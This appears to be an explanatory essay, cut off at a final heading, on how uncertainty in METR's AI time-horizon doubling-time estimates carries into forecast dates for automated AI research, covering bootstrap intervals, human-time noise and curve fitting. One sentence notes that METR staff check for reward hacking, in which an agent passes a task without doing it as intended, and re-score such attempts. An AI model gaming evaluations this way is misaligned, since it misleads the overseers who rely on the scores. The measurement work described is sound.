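# How uncertainty in AI doubling times carries into forecast dates for automated AI research

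## Time horizons, doubling times and forecast dates

Automated AI research is the stage at which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, from writing code to deciding which experiments to run. Forecasters try to date it because it could speed up later AI progress. Many of their forecasts start from the measured trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. Forecasters get a date by extending the trend to a task length that would amount to automation. The date depends on a starting point and a doubling time, both of which METR estimates from a few hundred tasks at most.

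### What a time horizon measures

One of METR's tasks is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, using conversion rules that have to be inferred from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out METR's method, lists the length of this task as 56 minutes.

Those are minutes of human work. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts, called human baselines, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and it did not want the slow attempts to dominate the estimate.

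AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it use tools such as a command line. In the 2025 paper each agent had about eight tries per task, and each try counted as a success or a failure. Agents nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and mostly fail at the longest, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

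In this equation, t is the task's length in human time, p is the predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of success. h is the agent's **time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. That rate is 50% unless a forecaster names another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, according to METR (2026). The curve therefore gave it a 50% chance on a task as long as the file conversion.

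In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that a horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends working; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task takes a freelancer or new hire two hours but may take someone who knows the code much less.

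A horizon also depends on the task suite, the set of tasks used to measure it, so the same model can have different horizons on different suites. METR has used TH1 (March 2025, 170 tasks), TH1.1 (January 2026, 228 tasks) and TH2, released in November 2026 with the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### From a straight line to a doubling time

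Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. On a linear chart with o3 at a height of one metre, GPT-2 would be a third of a millimetre above zero, and most of the models between them would be hard to tell apart. A logarithmic scale makes them easier to distinguish by giving every doubling the same height, so the step from two seconds to four takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two.

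Steady doubling appears as a straight line on such a chart. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the **doubling time**, which is the time the best available horizon takes to double, is 1/b years. A quick estimate uses only the two endpoints, two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. That is a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, some 74 months before o3, so each doubling took a little over six months on average. Kwa and colleagues instead fitted a line through all the leading models and got 207 days, nearly seven months. The endpoint estimate is shorter partly because o3 lies above the long-run line. Later estimates, based on newer suites and more recent models, are shorter still.

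METR chose an exponential trend, which is a straight line on its logarithmic chart, because it fitted the data best. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, it matched much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The method does not guarantee that the line will stay straight or that equal steps along it are equally hard. The statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

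### The basic forecast

A forecast needs one more ingredient, the **threshold**: the horizon, or other measured quantity, at which the forecaster counts research or coding as automated. The **crossing date** is the date on which the projected trend reaches it. In words, the crossing date is the starting date plus the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. As a formula:

crossing date = starting date + D × log₂(H / h₀)

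D is the doubling time, h₀ the starting horizon and H the threshold. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from h₀ to H.

Suppose the best horizon on 1 January 2027 is 40 hours, a working week, and doubles every four months. A threshold of 160 hours is two doublings away, so the trend crosses it eight months later, on 1 September 2027. These round numbers are close to reported figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in November that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

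If the threshold is instead 40,960 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, reaching it from 40 hours takes ten doublings. At four months each, they take 40 months, and the crossing date is 1 May 2030. This threshold is 256 times higher than the previous one, but the wait is only five times longer, so people who disagree enormously about how capable an AI must be can still forecast dates only a few years apart.

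### The milestones that forecasts date

The simplest milestone is a one-month horizon, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, the time a person typically works in a month. (Using 167 hours instead of 160 in the example above delays the crossing by about a week.) They chose a month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts given a month for a task would surpass people at tasks such as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take roughly a month to settle in and start doing useful work, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background a job requires.

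The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when two other milestones will be reached. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a more demanding milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep the world's best human researchers without any AI. They now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

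The one-month horizon is a benchmark result, so anyone with enough long tasks can test whether a model has reached it. Deciding whether AC or SAR has been reached requires judgements about companies, and about choices that no company actually faces. Two well-informed people could therefore disagree about whether a laboratory had reached either one on a given day. A forecaster who wants to date AC from the horizon trend must first decide which horizon AC corresponds to, which the task suite can't be used to determine.

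Some evidence suggests the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster now at METR, suspects that many month-long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably manage two weeks of work might handle much larger projects by dividing them up, and the right threshold could be lower than it appears.

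### Ranges, percentiles and medians

The dates worked out so far lack the error ranges that a real forecast should have. A percentile marks a position in a distribution of possible dates. If a forecaster's 20th percentile is 2028, they see a 20% chance that the event happens by then. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the event is as likely to have happened as not.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions on new data. A 95% credible interval is a range to which a person or model assigns 95% probability, given the data and some prior assumptions. Estimates of doubling times usually come with confidence intervals, but most readers interpret a range of future dates as a credible interval, however it is labeled, because they want to know how likely the event is to happen within that range.

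In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra set the median higher because the trend might have sped up.

Those two percentiles enclose 60% of the probability, so 15 to 40 hours is a 60% range. If the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, the same forecast written as a 95% range would run from about 8 to about 77 hours. The upper end nearly doubles only because the range covers a larger share of outcomes.

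It is misleading to compare an 80% range directly with a 95% range. In a normal distribution, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean and a 95% range extends 1.96, making the 95% range about one and a half times as wide. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval for the doubling time (166 to 240 days) but an 80% interval for the date of a one-month horizon (mid-2028 to mid-2030). Widening the date interval to 95% would stretch it from two years to about three. This conversion is rough because date distributions often have a longer tail on the late side, but it is far better than comparing the intervals unconverted.

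### Level error and slope error

On a logarithmic chart, the trend in time horizons is a straight line, and the forecast date is the point where it reaches the threshold. A **level error** multiplies all horizons by about the same factor, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. If the line shifts down, it reaches every threshold later by the same amount of time. A **slope error** is an error in the growth rate. If today's horizon is correct but growth is slower than estimated, the delay is small for a threshold just above today's horizon and increases with the number of doublings still to come.

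If the measured horizons are too high by a factor k, the date slips by D × log₂(k). If the doubling time is too short by some amount, the date slips by that amount multiplied by the number of doublings left. With the round numbers used earlier:

| Case | Wait for a threshold 2 measured doublings away | Wait for a threshold 10 measured doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| No error, doubling time of 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
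| Level error: true horizons are half the measured ones | 12 months | 44 months |
| Slope error: true doubling time is 5 months | 10 months | 50 months |

The level error shifts the forecast date by four months for both thresholds. The slope error shifts it by two months for the near threshold and ten months for the far one. The two errors have the same effect on the date when a threshold is four doublings away.

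When METR introduced the trend, it noted that an error of a factor of ten in the level of its measurements would shift the arrival of a capability by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at a seven-month doubling time and 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues also had a reason to trust the slope more than the level. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope much. A re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern when it allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times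 could move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that factor corresponds to a shift of about five months in either direction.

Even when the slope of a trend is more certain than its level, the slope can add more error to a forecast date if the threshold is far enough away. The questions for any such forecast are therefore how wide its date range should be, given the measurement errors and the distance to the threshold, and whether the published range is that wide.

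## Estimating a doubling time and its confidence interval

METR's 2025 paper estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR used thousands of task attempts to calculate one horizon per model, then fitted a line through the horizons to get the 207-day estimate. It repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled versions of the same attempts to get the interval.

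### From attempts to a horizon

METR first scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes, but others yield a score between 0 and 1, so METR sets a pass mark for them based on human performance. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks, the pass mark is the target that human baseliners had to reach. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning, it is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. METR now runs each model six times per task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes without doing the task as intended, and re-score any attempt where they find it.

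The next step is to fit the S-shaped curve described earlier to each model's results. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, in their re-analysis of METR's data, write the curve in a form that makes the fitting easier to follow:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

As before, t is a task's length and p is the chance of success. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80% (odds of four to one). The parameter α represents the model's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR picks the α and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. The horizon h is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so h = 2^(α/β).

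Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, and the log-odds of success change by 1.39 over that gap, so β is roughly 0.6 per doubling. With that β, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon has a 65% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks.

That is a shallow curve, so a small change in success rates produces a large change in the horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which passed about 75% of METR's first suite, compared with about 70% for GPT-5, but had a horizon roughly twice as long. At that rate, each additional percentage point of overall success lengthens the horizon by about 15%.

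METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a model that can do one can usually do the rest. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line:

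log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per year. For the 207-day estimate, b is 1.76, so horizons grew about 3.4-fold each year. METR uses ordinary least squares, which gives every model the same weight regardless of how uncertain its horizon is. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighting the models and found that it made little difference.

Release dates enter the calculation only at this last step and play no part in estimating the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR therefore observed the exponential growth and did not assume it. *How to game the METR plot* disputes this. It reproduces the trend from each model's overall success rate alone, and argues that steady doubling follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve.

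A METR employee replied under the post with a different curve fitted to the same results, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The exponential trend therefore doesn't seem to result from the choice of a logistic curve. The METR employee attributed it to the suite's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. If that is right, the doubling time depends on which tasks METR happened to include, and a confidence interval has to allow for this.

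### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

Building hundreds of suites to see how much the answer varies would cost far too much. METR instead imitates new suites by drawing at random from the one it has, a method known as the bootstrap. Its version is a **hierarchical bootstrap**, which re-estimates a result many times on resampled task families, tasks and attempts to see how much it varies. Each round has four steps:

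1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. Each draw is from the full list, so some families come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Refit every model's curve, read off the horizons, refit the line and record the doubling time.

After 10,000 rounds, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded doubling times. A later METR note on the paper's limitations, written by one of its main authors, estimates a total of roughly 300,000 curve fits.

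TH1.1 has 79 families, and an average round leaves out 29 of them. If the result depends mostly on a few families, the recorded doubling times will vary a lot from round to round.

Resampling only the attempts would make the estimate look far too precise. Six attempts by one model at one task are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it every time. Adding attempts per task would therefore narrow the interval only a little, and adding task families would narrow it much more.

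### METR's doubling times

METR published the following estimates in 2025 and January 2026. The first row comes from Kwa and colleagues and the rest from METR's announcement of TH1.1.

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2025 paper | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
| TH1, with later models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 197 days | not given |
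| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

Over the whole period, the two suites give doubling times within a day of each other, partly because both trend lines use the same horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From 2023 onwards, TH1.1 gives a doubling time about a fifth shorter than the other suite does. The starting year matters more than the suite, and on TH1.1 changing it moves the doubling time from 197 days to 89.

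If the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, horizons could grow 10.6-fold in a year at the short end or 4.8-fold at the long end.

Faisal's doubling time estimate from November 2026, when METR introduced TH2, was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is close to the fast end of the TH1.1 interval. If its relative uncertainty were the same as TH1.1's, its 95% interval would run from about 90 to 135 days. The actual interval could be narrower if TH2 measures long tasks better, or wider if the estimate relies on fewer models.

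### Why single horizons are so uncertain

The interval for any one model is much wider. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1. Its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (under 2 hours to over 21). If horizons double every four months, the trend takes 14 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. According to the METR note, it was entirely unclear whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

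Much of the interval's width came from a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*. Only 14 of TH1's 170 tasks took eight hours or more, compared with 31 of TH1.1's 228. On the larger suite, Opus 4.5's horizon rose only slightly, to 320 minutes, but its interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes, and the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

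TH1 also had few tasks of middling length. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. With so few tasks, one or two extra passes can noticeably lengthen a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, which suggests a horizon above one hour, but METR originally estimated 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long. The author suspects that most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which AI companies were cautious about training on at the time.

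The next table shows how the range varies along TH1.1. The last row is from Cotra (March 2026), and the others are METR's January figures.

| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
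| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The range is narrowest for o3, which has many tasks on either side of its horizon. GPT-4's wide range may come from a gap that Kwa and colleagues describe in the original suite. The suite's shortest tasks mostly take people 2 to 15 seconds and its HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes, so there are few tasks near GPT-4's horizon.

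Opus 4.6's range is wide because the model is near the upper limit of what the suite can measure. Suppose, to simplify, that the only useful evidence about a model is its success rate on eight-hour tasks, and that β is 0.6. If it passes half of them, its horizon is eight hours. At 60% the horizon is 13 hours, at 70% it is 21 hours, at 80% it is 40 hours and at 90% it is 101 hours. With 31 long tasks, each ten-point step is about three tasks. Three lucky passes therefore add five hours to the horizon of a model at 50%, but 61 hours to that of a model at 80%.

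For the same reason, the ranges for the newest models extend further above the estimate than below it. Some bootstrap rounds happen to leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. Those rounds put almost no upper limit on the horizon, but they still include many shorter tasks that the model passed, which set a lower limit.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues refer to this problem in the title of their November update, where they describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

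### Why the slope is better known than the horizons

There are two reasons a doubling time can have an error of only about 20% even when individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

An error in one model's horizon changes the slope less when the trend covers many doublings. The METR note argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same either way. Those values differ by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings, but horizons doubled about 12 times between GPT-2 and o3. A line drawn through only those two models would give a doubling time of 5.4 months with the lower value and 6.7 months with the higher. A mistake about GPT-2 has less effect in a regression on a dozen models.

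The other is that models share much of their error, because an easy or hard draw of tasks moves all their horizons together. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. The formula for the slope of the fitted line shows why a shared error does little harm:

b = Σ (dᵢ − d̄) × log₂ hᵢ / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here dᵢ is the release date of model i, hᵢ is its horizon, and d̄ is the average release date. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor k adds log₂ k to every log₂ hᵢ. The deviations from the average date sum to zero, so the additions cancel and b stays the same.

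Two models from TH1.1 show how much this helps. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings, at 151 days each. If both true horizons are half the measured ones, the doubling time is still 151 days. But if one measured horizon is twice its true value and the other is half, the doubling time is either 116 or 218 days, depending on which one is too high.

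The cancellation is only partial in practice. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the line steeper and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

A likely reason is that the horizons of models released several years apart depend on different parts of the suite. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks lasting a few minutes and Opus 4.5's on tasks lasting hours, so a suite with harder short tasks and easier long ones will steepen the trend. Errors should cancel best between models with similar horizons, but those models provide the least information about the growth rate because they are so few doublings apart.

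### What the interval covers

The 95% interval describes how much the estimated doubling time would be likely to vary if METR built other suites of the same size, chose tasks in the same way, and ran the same models on them. It reflects chance in which tasks are selected and in how the models' attempts turn out.

The switch to TH1.1 partly tested the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. The new doubling time, 131 days, is just inside it. METR points out that the interval describes entirely new sets of tasks, while these two suites overlap heavily. TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, updated 53 of those and added 73 new ones. Overlapping suites should agree more closely than unrelated ones, so the result is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

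If the suites shared no tasks, the gap between doubling times of 165 and 131 days would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable, by a rough calculation that treats every task as equally informative. Allowing for the overlap, the gap is between two and three standard errors, depending on whether updated tasks count as the same. The calculation ignores small differences in which models METR included, but it supports METR's conclusion that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap can't detect such a change because it only draws from tasks already in the suite.

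For some other questions, such as comparing results on the same tasks, the interval is too wide. METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a widely used alternative from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same TH1 tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The new estimate is within the Vivaria interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, but most of that interval reflects uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, and here the tasks were identical. When METR compared the results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. For the same reason, one model can be reliably better than another even if their intervals overlap, although a lead of 10% or 20% still means little, according to the METR note.

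The bootstrap also leaves the list of models unchanged. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models only in a separate check on their forecast of a one-month horizon. They had little confidence in the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models. TH1.1 launched with 11 state-of-the-art models. A growth rate based on so few points could have been different if a company had released one strong model a few months earlier or later, and the published interval does not account for that.

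The analysis choices also stay the same in every round. For instance, METR's standard method gives each model its own β, but Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. Kwa and colleagues tried several other variations, including different task weights, and the trend changed little.

Mistakes also repeat in every round. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The error had affected its published horizons, but the intervals could not reveal it because all 10,000 rounds would have contained it. The bootstrap also treats each task's human time as exact, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and estimated the other 26.

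## Measurement errors that the published intervals leave out

In every round of its bootstrap, METR uses the same human task times and the same kind of success curve, and assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The published interval therefore leaves out any error in the times, the curve or that assumption.

The effect on a forecast depends on which models the error touches. An error that multiplies all horizons equally is a level error. An error that inflates only the newest horizons gives the forecast too high a starting point and also makes the trend line too steep, so the doubling time comes out too short. These are the main errors that the bootstrap does not resample:

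| What is wrong | What it mainly moves |
|---|---|
| All human times, by the same factor | Level |
| Human times, at random | Level of the newest models, with a slight change in slope |
| Shape or steepness of the success curve | Level of the newest models, with a slight change in slope |
| A few public tasks that favour one model | Level of that model |
| Conversion from human time to AI difficulty | Slope |
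| Human times, by a factor that grows with task length | Slope |

### Noise in the human times

METR usually has only a few human attempts per task, and people's speeds vary. Alexander Barry measured this variation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026. On tasks that several people had completed, about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry approximated with the geometric mean. If a task truly takes an hour, most people therefore finish it in between 20 minutes and three hours. The geometric mean of three attempts is more accurate and should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length about 80% of the time.

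When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR later collected human times for some of these tasks, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of those times.

Random errors make some recorded task times too long and others too short, but they don't cancel out among the longest tasks. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately the ones whose times are too long, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who got lucky. A model that passes a "16-hour" task gets credit for 16 hours even if the task really takes eight. Weak models fail these tasks anyway, so their horizons barely change.

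To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). Nobody can remove the noise from METR's times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors and refitted the horizons, 200 times at each of several noise levels, then fitted this curve:

horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(cλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and the constant c is how fast the horizon grows with noise. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise and gives an estimate of the noise-free horizon.

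For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that one extra dose of noise lengthens the horizon by about 57%. Extrapolating the curve backwards shortens the horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This extrapolation is shaky because the effect on Opus 4.6 ranged from nothing to a 150% increase in the simulations with λ near 1, and no data can show whether the curve keeps its shape below λ = 0. METR's overall estimate is a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible. As a cruder check, Barry capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

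Horizons at an 80% success rate need the opposite correction because noise makes them too short, by perhaps 20%. A forecast that starts from an 80% horizon therefore probably starts a little too low.

The SIMEX analysis showed no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction would make the trend less steep. Suppose a trend is based on 12 models spread evenly over three years and has a doubling time of 131 days. Cutting the last two horizons by 30% lengthens the doubling time to about 138 days, and a 60% cut lengthens it to about 149. Both are inside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. The 30% cut also lowers the forecast's starting point, which delays every crossing date by half a doubling time, or about two months if horizons double every four months. For most thresholds, this delay is larger than the one from the change in slope.

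In January, METR wrote that independent noise in the baselines had minimal impact on its results. This is still roughly true of the doubling time but no longer of the newest horizons, because the best models now pass most of the suite and their horizons depend on its longest and least reliably timed tasks.

### Errors that shift every horizon

ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, published on 29 November 2026, addresses the same problem without extrapolating. METR's calculation leaves out failed human attempts and treats each task's length as exact, even when it is the average of two or three completion times or a researcher's estimate. ErnestScribbler allowed for all three sources of error and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

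Including the error in human times made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. If that error is independent of the sampling error, their variances add, so the human-time error is a little over half as large as the sampling error. If the change of up to 10% in doubling times is an independent margin of error, combining it with the roughly 20% margin of METR's interval gives about 22%.

The doubling time is stable because most of these changes affect old and new models about equally. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, assuming a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. That factor is close to the spread in Barry's model, where one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.2. The two analyses use different methods, so their agreement is some evidence that human times vary that much.

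The level of the measured horizons depends partly on convention. METR leaves out failed attempts because, according to its January note, people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. But a person who works for six hours without finishing has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Counting failures in this way raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%. Hiring faster people would lower them, and METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

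At four months per doubling, a 25% increase in horizons brings a crossing date forward by nearly six weeks, and a 47% increase by nearly ten. Those shifts apply only if the forecaster measures the threshold in the same kind of hours as the horizon. A month of work by a top engineer at an AI laboratory may be considerably more than a month by METR's standard.

### Success curves that are too shallow

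METR's S-shaped curve implies that a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do, and these failures strongly influence the fit. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts against a curve about as heavily as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve fits such failures better because it predicts a few of them, but it also crosses 50% at a different task length.

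Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its horizon is about 20 hours. If they fall by 0.8, its horizon is about 13 hours. A weaker model that passes 20% of four-minute tasks has a horizon of 48 seconds on the shallower curve and 72 seconds on the steeper one. Curves that are too shallow therefore overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones, which makes the doubling time look too short.

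Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's software penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty shortened the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR published its 131-day estimate in January, before the correction, so that figure was probably a little too short.

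To find out how much the choice of curve matters, Barry fitted 11 alternatives. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, some used different S-shapes, and others dropped the S-shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. Estimates for other models generally changed less.

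Barry also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. This agrees with Nguyen and Fithian's comparison and suggests that fitting a separate steepness for each model, as METR does, adds more noise than information. The shared steepness gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

Applying the curve correction and the noise correction one after the other would probably count much of the same error twice. A 35% cut followed by a 36% cut would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to five. But when the curves share one steepness, removing the noise lowers the horizon by only 6%, which suggests that noise inflates the horizon mostly by making individual curves too shallow. When METR applied SIMEX to four versions of the S-shaped curve, the noise-free horizons were all between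 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Starting a forecast from about seven and a half hours instead of 12 therefore accounts for both problems, and it makes the forecast dates less than three months later if the horizon doubles every four months.

### Public tasks

AI companies could train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate newer models' scores. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

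Nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench research problems, all of them public. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, and Opus 4.6 passed it every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve optimizing a program or a model, so Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine.

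On that reading, the drop is mostly sampling error, which the bootstrap already includes. It still shows how much can depend on five tasks. A 40% cut to only the last of 12 models lengthens a doubling time of 131 days to about 136. Applying the noise correction to the private tasks alone brings the estimate for Opus 4.6 to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the bottom of its published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Reasonable choices of method can therefore move the estimate to the bottom of the interval before any allowance for chance.

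### Cheap doublings between 2 and 30 minutes

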